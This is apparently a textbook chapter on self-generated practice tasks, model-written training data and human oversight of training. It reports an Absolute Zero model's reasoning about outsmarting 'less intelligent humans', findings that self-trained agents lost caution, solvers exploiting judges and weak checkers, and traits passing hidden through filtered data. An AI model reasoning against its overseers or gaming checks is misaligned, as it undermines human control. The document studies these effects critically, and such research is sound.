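In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences were simple, such as "cats chase dogs", while others had clauses inside clauses, such as "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase". To predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, the network had to keep track of a noun from several words earlier.

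The network failed when it trained on the full mixture from the start. Elman then split training into five phases, beginning with 10,000 simple sentences. The share of complex sentences rose by 25 percentage points in each later phase, reaching 100% in the last. The network learned the language and handled new sentences well. It also succeeded on the full mixture when Elman limited its memory to three or four words at first and then lengthened it in stages.

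In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that similar networks learned such languages at least as well without starting small. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, acknowledge that this work seriously questioned Elman's conclusions, but they thought the idea deserved another test and gave it a formal definition. Let $P(z)$ be the mixture of examples that the network should eventually learn from. At stage $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1, it trains on

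$$Q_\lambda(z)\propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

where $W_\lambda(z)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for each example. The sequence is a curriculum if no weight ever falls, every weight ends at 1, and the mixture becomes steadily more varied. Nothing in the definition specifies which examples are easy, so a person has to supply that judgement.

In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. They started with easy shapes (squares, circles and equilateral triangles), then switched to the full range. The network did best when the easy shapes took up half of the maximum training time. Mixing both sets from the start gave worse results, so the benefit did not come just from having more examples. They suggested that easy examples smooth the search for good weights and lead it to solutions that training would otherwise miss.

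Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) ran a far larger test in *When Do Curricula Work?*, with over 25,000 networks and four image datasets. They ranked images by how reliably other networks classified them, then introduced the images from easiest to hardest, from hardest to easiest, or in random order. On the main datasets, they tried 180 schedules for how fast to add images. With ordinary training times, no order did significantly better than standard training. Some schedules beat the average standard run, but a few out of 180 would do so by luck, and the best of an equally large set of standard runs did just as well.

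Starting with easy images did help when Wu and colleagues cut training to a tenth of its usual length or less, or gave many of the images wrong labels. In two of the cases with wrong labels that they examined, the best schedules effectively ignored the mislabelled images, so the gain there came from selecting data rather than ordering it. They warn against applying their results to very different tasks. Large language models, for instance, learn from messy text and often go through most of it only once, which is closer to the conditions in which a curriculum helped.

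### Regret and the problem of impossible tasks

Wu and colleagues fixed their rankings before training began, so the order could not adapt to what a network had learned. In self-play, AlphaZero's opponent improved along with it, but the game stayed the same. A machine that also varies the task needs a way to measure whether a new task is worth practising.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with mazes. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, here the positions of the walls, the goal and the starting point. Choosing these positions at random rarely produces anything like a maze. Training a second network, the adversary, to choose positions that make the learner fail is no better, because the adversary can wall off the goal.

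Their method, PAIRED, adds a third network. The learner, called the protagonist, and another agent, called the antagonist, both attempt each maze. The adversary's reward is the regret, the difference between their scores:

$$\text{regret}=U(\text{antagonist})-U(\text{protagonist})$$

Suppose an agent scores 0 for failing and up to 1 for reaching the goal, with more for getting there faster.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
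|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour the protagonist has not mastered | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long detour the protagonist has not mastered | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

An impossible maze gives the adversary no reward because the antagonist fails too. The highest regret comes from the easiest maze the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the regret disappears and the adversary has to find a harder one.

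The protagonist and antagonist both start with random weights, and neither is designed to be the stronger learner. But training rewards the antagonist and the adversary for the same thing, so the adversary favours mazes that suit the antagonist. True regret would compare the protagonist with the best possible player, and the antagonist is only a stand-in for that player. Dennis and colleagues also measure the gap between the antagonist's best score and the protagonist's average score, which can be positive even if the two are equally good.

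In tests on mazes that people had designed, PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against the purely hostile adversary managed 10% and 0%, and those trained on random layouts solved neither. PAIRED taught its agents something the other methods did not, but they still failed most of the time.

An earlier system, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), evolves many obstacle courses at once, with gaps, stumps and rough ground, for simulated two-legged walkers. It changes the courses, trains a walker on each, and regularly tests whether a walker from one course does better on another. Some of the resulting courses were too hard for walkers trained on them from scratch, or even for walkers trained on a direct sequence of gradually harder versions. Solving them required skills from apparently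 unrelated courses, and a person planning a curriculum would have had trouble predicting which ones. People still limit the difficulty, because POET discards courses using a score threshold they choose by hand, much as GREMLIN's handwritten filter decides which random games to keep.

### Absolute Zero

A language model can write its own practice problems, but it also needs correct answers to them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) gets these answers by running code. One model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. As solver, it must work out the program, the input or the output from the other two.

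Suppose the program reverses a word, the input is "mango" and the output is "ognam". There are three types of task:

- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on hidden examples.

The interpreter rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages, or give different results when run twice. It also checks the solver's answers. Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

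The solver attempts each task several times, and its success rate $\bar r$ determines the proposer's reward:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A task gets a reward of 0.75 if the solver succeeds a quarter of the time, 0.5 if it succeeds half the time, and 0 if it never succeeds. This reward serves the same purpose as regret in PAIRED but needs no second learner, because a single success shows that the task is possible.

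Zhao and colleagues say this formula rewards moderate difficulty most, although on its face it favours tasks that the solver almost always fails. They are roughly right if the solver makes only a few attempts, because a very hard task will often produce no successes at all. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the solver makes $n$ independent attempts, the proposer's average reward is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n$$

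With eight attempts, this is highest at $p\approx0.26$, and with 64 attempts, at $p\approx0.06$. Whoever chooses the number of attempts therefore also chooses how hard the curriculum will be, even though the number looks like a technical setting.

The table compares models trained this way with models trained on problems people had collected. All started from some version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, and the scores are averages over standard tests.

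| Training problems | Starting version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-posed | Coder | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| 22,000 human coding problems | Coder | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| 12,000 human coding problems | Instruct | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Self-posed | Base | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| 57,000 human mathematics problems | Base | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model outscored the best one trained on human problems, by 50.4 to 48.6, but the two started from different versions of Qwen. With the Base version, human mathematics problems worked better than self-posed ones. Human problems also did slightly better with Llama 3.1, another open-weight model, by 20.5 to 19.2. These results suggest that self-posed tasks are roughly as good as human ones for models of this size. That is still impressive, because training on self-posed tasks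 raised the mathematics score of either version of Qwen by more than ten points without using any ordinary mathematics problems.

In this experiment, the variety that people had built into the tasks mattered more than rewarding the proposer for picking the right difficulty. Full training raised the Base version's overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. When the team trained only the solver and let the proposer write tasks without a reward, the score still reached 45.4. It fell further, to 43.3, when they removed two of the three task types, and to 43.8 when they stopped showing the proposer examples of earlier tasks.

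### R-Zero and its self-made answers

R-Zero does without the interpreter. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, make two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger earns

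$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. For training the Solver, the system keeps only questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

For example, suppose the Solver answers 12 six times, 15 three times and 9 once, and the true answer is 15. The Challenger receives a reward of 0.8, the question passes the filter, and training then rewards the Solver for the wrong answer, 12. An ambiguous question can also split the Solver's answers, and the Challenger's reward doesn't distinguish it from a hard one.

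Huang and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong by taking 200 questions from each round and treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The table also shows how the first round's Solver did on each set of questions, and the 4-billion-weight model's average mathematics score after each round.

| Round | Self-made answers that were right | Fixed Solver's score on the questions | Model's score on standard tests |
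|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 59% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 53% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 47% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | – | 46.5 |

As the questions got harder, the self-made answers got worse. Some of this decline may be due to GPT-4o, which probably also makes more mistakes on harder questions. The model's own test score fell after the fourth round, though it remained well above where it started. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round. Larger models peaked later, but all three sizes tested eventually declined. Wrong answers are a plausible cause, but these measurements alone don't prove it.

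Up to that point the method worked well. Three rounds of R-Zero improved the 4-billion-weight model about as much as training on human-labelled mathematics problems, which brought it to 49.0. Using R-Zero first and then the human-labelled problems brought it to 51.3, higher than either alone. When the Challenger was not trained, the model reached only 45.0, so learning to choose questions mattered more in R-Zero than in Absolute Zero.

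### From questions to whole environments

In 2026 researchers extended self-posed tasks mainly by finding more kinds of task that software could check. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains an agent to answer questions by searching for information. Its proposer writes questions with verifiable answers, and the agent matched or beat strong agents that had learned from human-curated questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) lets a model practise reasoning about pictures without a supplied set of images. A proposer describes a picture and asks a question about it, a second model writes code that draws the picture, and a third answers the question. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) records why the solver keeps making mistakes and writes new questions about those causes, which is more specific than choosing questions the solver gets right about half the time.

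Agents that use tools or move around need whole environments to practise in. Language models can write these environments as programs, which allows a much wider range of tasks than placing walls on a grid. *Learning What to Practice* describes SPADE, a system that stores past environments with their regret scores and uses them to guide the design of new ones. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes SimWorld Studio, which builds three-dimensional scenes and tests them with physics and vision checks.

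Impossible tasks can become a problem again in these systems. In *COvolve* (2026), one language model writes levels and another writes programs to play them, and the first gains whatever the second loses. The same incentive led Dennis and colleagues' hostile adversary to wall off the goal, so a design like this needs some other way to ensure that levels are solvable.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, describes agents that also write a program to check answers to each task they invent. The program gives a definite verdict, but a flawed program can give a wrong one. If a model sets the task of finding the cheapest flight but writes a check that accepts any flight, training will reward answers that ignore price. This can't happen in the same way in Absolute Zero, because the interpreter determines the answer by running the task itself.

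### Unwanted behaviour after self-training

Zhao and colleagues noticed some alarming reasoning in the Llama model they trained with Absolute Zero. In one case, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. A few strange passages are weak evidence that the training caused this kind of reasoning, and the model did nothing harmful in the example.

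*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) offers better evidence, because it measured safety before and after training. It reran Absolute Zero on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps, and their safety scores fell as training went on. It also tested an agent that learns to operate a computer from a curriculum it generates itself. After this training, the agent no longer avoided clicking on phishing websites.

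Nobody had asked for less caution, but nothing in the tasks or rewards encouraged the model to stay cautious. When an interpreter only checks whether an output is correct, a model earns no reward for refusing a dangerous request. Training on harmless problems written by people can also make a model less cautious, so the cause may be narrow training in general rather than the model setting its own tasks. Comparing self-posed and human-posed tasks with the same checker and amount of training would help separate these explanations.

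### What people still decide

The "zero" in these systems' names refers to the lack of human-written practice tasks. But the starting models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code, and the gains depended heavily on which model was used. Absolute Zero raised the overall score of a Qwen coding model with 14 billion weights by 13.2 points, that of a Qwen coding model with 3 billion weights by 5.7, and that of Llama 3.1 by 3.2.

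People also decide what counts as a task. Zhao and colleagues chose the three task types, the programming language, the banned packages and the penalties for badly formatted answers. Huang and colleagues restricted the Challenger to mathematics and wrote the penalty for repetition. Removing that penalty lowered the average mathematics score by about three points. Within these limits, no person picks the individual problems.

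Deciding when to stop training requires information from outside the training loop. R-Zero rewards agreement among the Solver's answers, but those answers can agree and still be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested the 4-billion-weight model on problems whose answers people already knew, and found that it was best after three rounds. Without such tests, they could easily have kept training a model that was getting worse.

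The checker matters most, because it determines what the model can learn to do better. With an interpreter, a proposer can invent problems that no person has read and still get reliable answers. However, *Skill Self-Play* (2026) points out that outside verification keeps training within narrow areas. A model can practise predicting a program's output for as long as someone pays for the computing, but an interpreter can't check whether an essay is insightful or whether advice to a grieving friend is kind. R-Zero uses a vote instead of an interpreter, but Huang and colleagues say it would also be difficult to apply to creative writing or dialogue, because the vote needs answers that are clearly the same or different.

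When no program can check an answer, a model can judge it. *J-Zero* (2026), for example, adds a judge to the challenger and solver. But a solver trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) proposes separating quality from superficial features like length and style, and training classifiers to detect answers that exploit those features. It also suggests using expert demonstrations and scoring rubrics. People are likely to remain closely involved in this kind of training, either by writing down what a good answer looks like or by choosing the model that judges.

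## Who makes the training data

Practice problems are a small part of what a language model learns from. Most of its training is next-token prediction on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Models now select much of that text and write a growing share of it.

### From labelled photographs to filtered web pages

AlexNet trained on photographs from ImageNet, and people had checked the label of every one. ImageNet's makers chose its categories from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning. They collected candidate pictures with search engines and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed.

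Text needs no labels when a model is learning to predict the next word, because the text already contains the answer. Early language models such as GPT (2018) learned from collections that people had picked, mainly books and Wikipedia. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers then moved to hundreds of gigabytes of web pages, and eventually to most of the web that a program can reach. Developers still chose the sources and wrote simple rules for dropping junk, but nobody read the pages.

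When the supply of new web text levelled off, developers began using models to select the best of it. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection, the makers wrote a description of an educational page. Llama 3 scored a sample of pages against it from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learned to imitate those scores and rated the rest. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small open model, kept pages with a score of at least 3, about a quarter of them. People defined quality and set the cut-off, and a model determined which pages passed.

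Selection has a large effect. Niklaus and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion weights on pages grouped by quality score. Models trained on pages with scores of 4 or 5 averaged 11.8 over 12 tests, while those trained on pages with scores of 0 or 1 averaged 8.8. Training on DCLM, a web collection whose makers used a different quality classifier, gave an average of 13.8, so the definition of quality matters too.

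Errors in a filter are easy to miss at this scale. Developers at the chip company NVIDIA had already begun training the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) when they noticed that their quality classifiers were giving high scores to translated adverts and small talk. A flat cut-off also ignores differences in quality among the pages it keeps. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that repeating the better pages more often worked better than a flat cut-off, at least in models of a billion weights.

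### Choosing the mixture

Developers also decide how much of each kind of text to use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes 20 trillion tokens in 19 categories, from code to legal documents. The developers planned a simple curriculum, favouring variety in the first 15 trillion tokens and quality in the last 5 trillion.

Developers increasingly use small experiments to set the exact share of each kind of text in the training data. *Olmix* (2026) describes a method that trains many small models on different mixtures and uses the results to weight each kind of text. With 24 kinds of text, its most thorough setting takes 64 runs. Developers keep adding and revising sources, and recomputing the affected weights each time brought the total to between 216 and 272 runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of six open models, describes choosing the mixture by the benchmark scores a full-size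 model trained on it is expected to reach. People pick the benchmarks, so they decide the contents of the training text indirectly, by choosing which tests count.

People still choose some shares of the training mixture by judgement. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gave Indian languages 10% of an extra 100 billion tokens to improve a model's handling of them. Experiments had shown that a larger share would help further, with diminishing returns, but no experiment could settle how much of the rest of the mixture to give up for better Hindi.

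### Text that models write

Developers make most synthetic text by having a model rewrite web pages. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA ran five prompts on pages of fairly good quality with a Qwen3 model, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model for which the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. If all of them went into the full mixture of 20 trillion tokens, the synthetic share was around two fifths, but the developers give no exact figure. *K2-Horizon* reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in its training text. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, filtered and synthetic web pages together make up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second.

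Adding rewritten text to web text can make training faster. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models at Meta for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text by itself was no faster than web text, and textbooks that a model had generated from keywords were worse.

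However, their web text was unfiltered, so filtering might have achieved part of the same gain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) supports this suspicion with a smaller comparison, which continued training a model on web pages that had already passed a strict filter, on question-and-answer versions of those pages, or on both. The average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439, respectively.

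Niklaus and colleagues tested what makes rewritten text useful. The table shows average scores for four ways of rewriting the same kind of page. For comparison, DCLM's web pages alone scored 13.77.

| Page rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with solution | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table with a question about it | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| List of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
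| Step-by-step tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The prompt, a few sentences written by a person, mattered more than the size of the model that did the rewriting. Scores ranged from 11.81 to 15.31 across all the prompts tested. With the mathematics prompt, a model with 1 billion weights scored higher than one with 27 billion (15.31 versus 14.76).

Some of the gain comes from rewriting pages into the format of the tests. The table format raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense from 9.25 to 7.66.

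The generator's writing patterns also enter the data. When Niklaus and colleagues prompted a Qwen3 model for 10,000 mathematics problems, 7,619 of them began with "Problem:". Another model, SmolLM2, followed instructions less reliably but wrote more varied text, and models trained on its output learned more.

Models write training data about values as well as facts. For one dataset in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA chose moral situations and norms from existing collections and had a Qwen3 model, made by another company, write the reasoning that leads to each answer.

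| Kind of data | What people decide | What a model determines |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | The categories and each label | Nothing |
| Raw web text | The sources and some simple rules | Nothing |
| Filtered web text | What counts as quality, and the cut-off | Which pages pass |
| Rewritten text | The source pages, the prompt and the share | The wording, and what to leave out |

### A prior written as a data generator

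People can also write the program that generates the data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, did this for spreadsheets. Their network, TabPFN, fills in a missing column, such as which patients in a table have a disease. It learned to do so entirely from invented tables, which a program makes as follows:

1. It draws the number of rows and columns and a level of difficulty at random.
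2. It draws a random diagram of causes, in which arrows connect quantities. Each arrow stands for a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree.
3. For every row, it feeds random noise into the top of the diagram and computes everything below, adding more noise along the way.
4. It picks some of the quantities as visible columns and another as the column to predict.
5. It makes the table more realistic, for example by deleting some values.

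TabPFN learns to predict hidden entries in a table's answer column from the rest of the table. Training ends after about 100 million tables, and the weights stay fixed from then on. To use TabPFN on a real table, someone gives it all the rows at once, and it predicts the missing answers.

This procedure turns the program into a prior. Let $D$ be the rows with known answers, $x$ a new row, $y$ its answer, and $q$ the network's prediction. Training lowers the average of $-\log q(y\mid x,D)$ over the generated tables. For any particular $D$ and $x$, this average splits into two parts:

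$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y\mid x,D)\big]=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,q\big)$$

Here $p(y\mid x,D)$ is how often $y$ is the answer among all generated tables that contain those rows. The first part, $H(p)$, measures how unpredictable the answer is, and the network cannot change it. The second part measures the mismatch between $p$ and $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q=p$. Perfect training would therefore give $q=p$, which *TabClustPFN* (2026) writes out as

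$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int \pi(y\mid x)\,p(\pi\mid D)\,d\pi$$

Each $\pi$ is a process the program could have used to make the table. The formula averages the predictions of all these processes, weighting each process by its probability given $D$. This is Bayesian prediction, with the program as the prior.

The oatmeal example from the start shows how much the program matters. After six bowls, four functions remained: A (tasty if hot), B and C (which depend on all three features), and D (tasty if hot and dull). Suppose three networks train on invented oatmeal tables from three different programs.

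The first program draws each of the 256 functions with equal probability. The second program draws how many features matter (one, two or three), then which ones, and then a function that depends on exactly those. Two functions depend on a given feature alone, ten depend on both features in a given pair and no others, and 218 depend on all three. The second program draws A with probability $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac1{18}$, D with probability $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac1{10}=\tfrac1{90}$, and B and C with probability $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac1{218}=\tfrac1{654}$ each. The third program uses only functions that depend on exactly two features.

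| Program | A | B | C | D | Chance that a hot, bright bowl with no smell is tasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions equally likely | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Number of features drawn first | 80% | 2% | 2% | 16% | 82% |
| Always two features | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A and B predict that this bowl is tasty, so the last column is the sum of their shares. All three networks could have the same architecture, objective and update rule, and all receive the same six bowls. Their predictions differ only because a few lines differ in the programs that made their training data. The third program is a hard prior, and if A is true, its network will be confident and wrong.

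Hollmann and colleagues use this deliberately. They wanted TabPFN to cope with gaps in a table, so they put gaps in the invented tables and let the model learn a way to handle them. *DCD-PFN* (2026) takes the same approach to data whose patterns drift over time, generating the invented tables from causal diagrams that also change over time.

On 57 real datasets of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did best on average. With default settings it scored 0.939 at classification, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees. Scores are scaled so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which makes small differences look large. In 2.8 seconds, TabPFN beat a combination of the strongest rivals that had been tuned for four hours. However, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) reports equal performance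 on medical data.

Hollmann and colleagues present TabPFN as the next step after learned filters replaced HOG and SIFT. The comparison holds for the learning method, which people used to write and training now produces. But people wrote the family of causal diagrams used to generate the training data, so the handcrafted prior is now in that data, and its assumptions shape every prediction.

### A prior about language

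In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used generated data to give an ordinary neural network a prior about grammar. They started with a program that generates formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The program builds each rule from a few basic operations, such as joining two pieces or repeating one, and is more likely to produce rules with fewer operations.

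Their network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. It trained in two nested loops, like the systems that discover update rules, but the outer loop adjusted the network's starting weights rather than the update rule. In each inner loop, a copy of the network learned one invented language. After 25,000 languages, the network differed from a standard one only in its starting weights.

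McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages that its earlier training had not included. It learned from almost as few examples as a Bayesian model with the prior written in, while a standard network needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, and the network took at most two and a half minutes. This speed let the team train the network on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children, which was too much for the Bayesian model. After this training, it handled recursion, such as phrases inside phrases, better than a standard network.

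In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that McCoy and Griffiths gave their network a prior. In their view, a Bayesian prior belongs in the objective, and McCoy and Griffiths only found favourable starting weights. The dispute is partly about the word "prior", since favourable starting weights do count as an inductive prior in the broad sense.

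The experiments by Well and colleagues are harder to answer. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each test language after 6 to 15 passes through its examples. When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the network began to memorise, and its error on new strings rose. They also tested a language in which a run of A's is followed by an equally long run of B's. After 1,000 examples with runs of up to 16, the network scored perfectly on the original test, which used only the 25 most common strings, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only for runs of up to 38. With 100,000 examples, that limit rose to 45. The Bayesian model had learned the rule itself, which works for runs of any length.

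The network had learned a useful preference but not the exact rule. Someone who writes a prior into training data can't assume that the network will apply it far beyond the examples, the way a program with the same prior would.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks can now match many abilities that once seemed to require explicit symbols. They point out that these networks typically learn from data that symbolic systems generated. On their account, grammar and logic still explain a great deal about what a network learns, even though nobody builds them into it.

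### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Anyone can read a program that generates oatmeal tables and find its assumptions. A language model that generates data also has preferences, but nobody can read them off its weights, and they may leave no visible trace in what it writes. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that another model can acquire such preferences anyway, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the same basic design:

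1. They instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything else.
4. A student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of these lists.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that students trained on 25,800 lists named the cat between 3% and 87% of the time, depending on the training method.

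Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect requires teacher and student to start from the same base model. One proposed explanation is that changing one of a network's outputs always slightly changes others. Suppose that in one model, anything that makes the word "cat" more likely also makes 087 a little more likely. A teacher with a preference for cats will then write 087 slightly too often. Training the student to write 087 more often will make "cat" more likely too. In a model with different weights, 087 may have no connection with cats. Feng and colleagues did, however, find weak transfer between different base models.

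Changing the context can also remove most of the effect. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the conversation began with the standard instruction used in training. Without that instruction, the figure was 13%, close to the 9% before training.

The two teams disagree about the role of LoRA, a cheap way to retrain a model. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns a small correction:

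$$W=W_0+BA$$

$B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and their shared dimension is called the rank. A full 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, but a rank-1 correction to it has only 8,000. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they retrained all the weights. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

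When Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the step size tuned separately for each rank, the effect fell steadily as the rank rose. The 87% came from students with a rank-1 correction, and the 3% from students whose weights could all change. A penalty on large weight changes also made high-rank students pick up the preference, so the difference is not specific to LoRA. More data had the same effect, even when all the weights could change, but this took orders of magnitude more lists.

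This is surprising because developers use such restrictions to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Feng and colleagues suspect the cause is a preference for simple solutions. A student could imitate the teacher's numbers through many separate small adjustments, or through one broad change that also makes it love cats. A tight restriction leaves little room for the separate adjustments. If this is right, the kind of prior that helps networks generalise also helps them pick up hidden traits.

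Other work suggests that the channel is fairly robust. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) instilled the preference by adding a fixed pattern to the teacher's internal values instead of instructing it. The transfer became more reliable, could carry whole phrases, and did not need LoRA. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that random numbers and gibberish carry a preference better than medical text does.

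A related effect, phantom transfer, does pass between unrelated models. A teacher model with some preference answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to reveal that preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that the remaining answers held subtle traces of the preference, which people and models could often spot, so the filter had probably missed them.

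Hidden preferences of this kind need a shared starting model to transfer, which limits the practical risk. They should mostly fail to transfer when NVIDIA trains on text from a Qwen model. They are more likely to transfer when a company trains a model on the output of an earlier version, or when a model learns from problems it wrote itself. Visible traits pass on whether or not the models share a starting model, much as SimpleFold learned from structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted.

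### Model collapse

Training on model-written data can also lose information. Suppose a phrase appears in one document in a thousand, and a model that has learned this exact frequency writes a thousand new documents. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is $0.999^{1000}\approx37\%$. If that happens and the next model trains only on those documents, the phrase will be missing from its training data and from that of every model after it. Over many generations, rare facts and unusual wording disappear first, a decline researchers call model collapse.

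*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes model collapse as inevitable when each generation trains only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. Theorists disagree about how fully real data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which keeping the real data alongside all the synthetic data stops errors from growing without limit, and another in which it only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

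Part of this disagreement comes from whether the problem is defined as errors that grow with every generation or as errors that stop shrinking as more data is added. Mixing in real data has been shown to keep errors from growing under certain conditions, but they may still stop shrinking.

The language-model experiments are more reassuring, at least for rewritten text. Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of rewritten text from 10% to 90%, and every mixture beat web text alone, with the best results between 60% and 80%. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rewritten pages but did find the predicted pattern with invented textbooks. A rewritten page takes its content from an existing document, which supplies variety the generator lacks. Both teams studied a single generation of training, so their results don't show what happens when each new model rewrites the text for the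 next.

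## Does less hand-design mean less human control?

Developers have handed many of their old choices to machines, from features and update rules to practice problems and training text. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they gave up control in the process. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers first built AI from rules, then from handcrafted features. Later systems learned their features, and the latest learn them without human supervision.
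2. "At each step, humans have had less and less oversight."
3. Competition to build the most impressive models drove these steps.
4. The trend will continue, leading to systems that pursue open-ended goals, adapt after release and improve themselves.

Hendrycks thinks AI lost three valuable properties as machine learning replaced hand-design. Older programs were transparent, so people could read and explain their rules. They were modular, with separate components for separate jobs. They also had mathematical guarantees of efficiency and correctness. Hendrycks gives Deep Blue as an example.

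The history in the first premise is roughly right but too simple. Hand-designed parts sometimes come back, as with rotary position encoding in language models. Unsupervised learning is also only one stage in training a language model. Developers then train it on example answers and on people's judgements of its answers, to make it behave in particular ways.

Hendrycks also gives Deep Blue too much credit. Alpha-beta search guarantees only that its shortcuts never make the final choice worse according to the program's evaluation function. Nobody proved that the designers had valued the features in that function correctly.

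### Choosing, predicting and correcting

Whether people have lost oversight depends on what they want to be able to do. They may want to choose a system's parts, predict what it will do, or correct it when it does something they dislike.

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | Current language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the parts | People wrote the chess features | People supplied the rules, architecture and objective, but no chess features | People choose the architecture, objective, data sources and desired behaviour, but not the features |
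| Predicting what it will do | Only legal moves, but often surprising ones | Only legal moves, but often surprising ones | Almost any text, and any action its tools allow |
| Correcting it | Edit the code | Change the training or the search | Change its instructions, retrain it or block some outputs |

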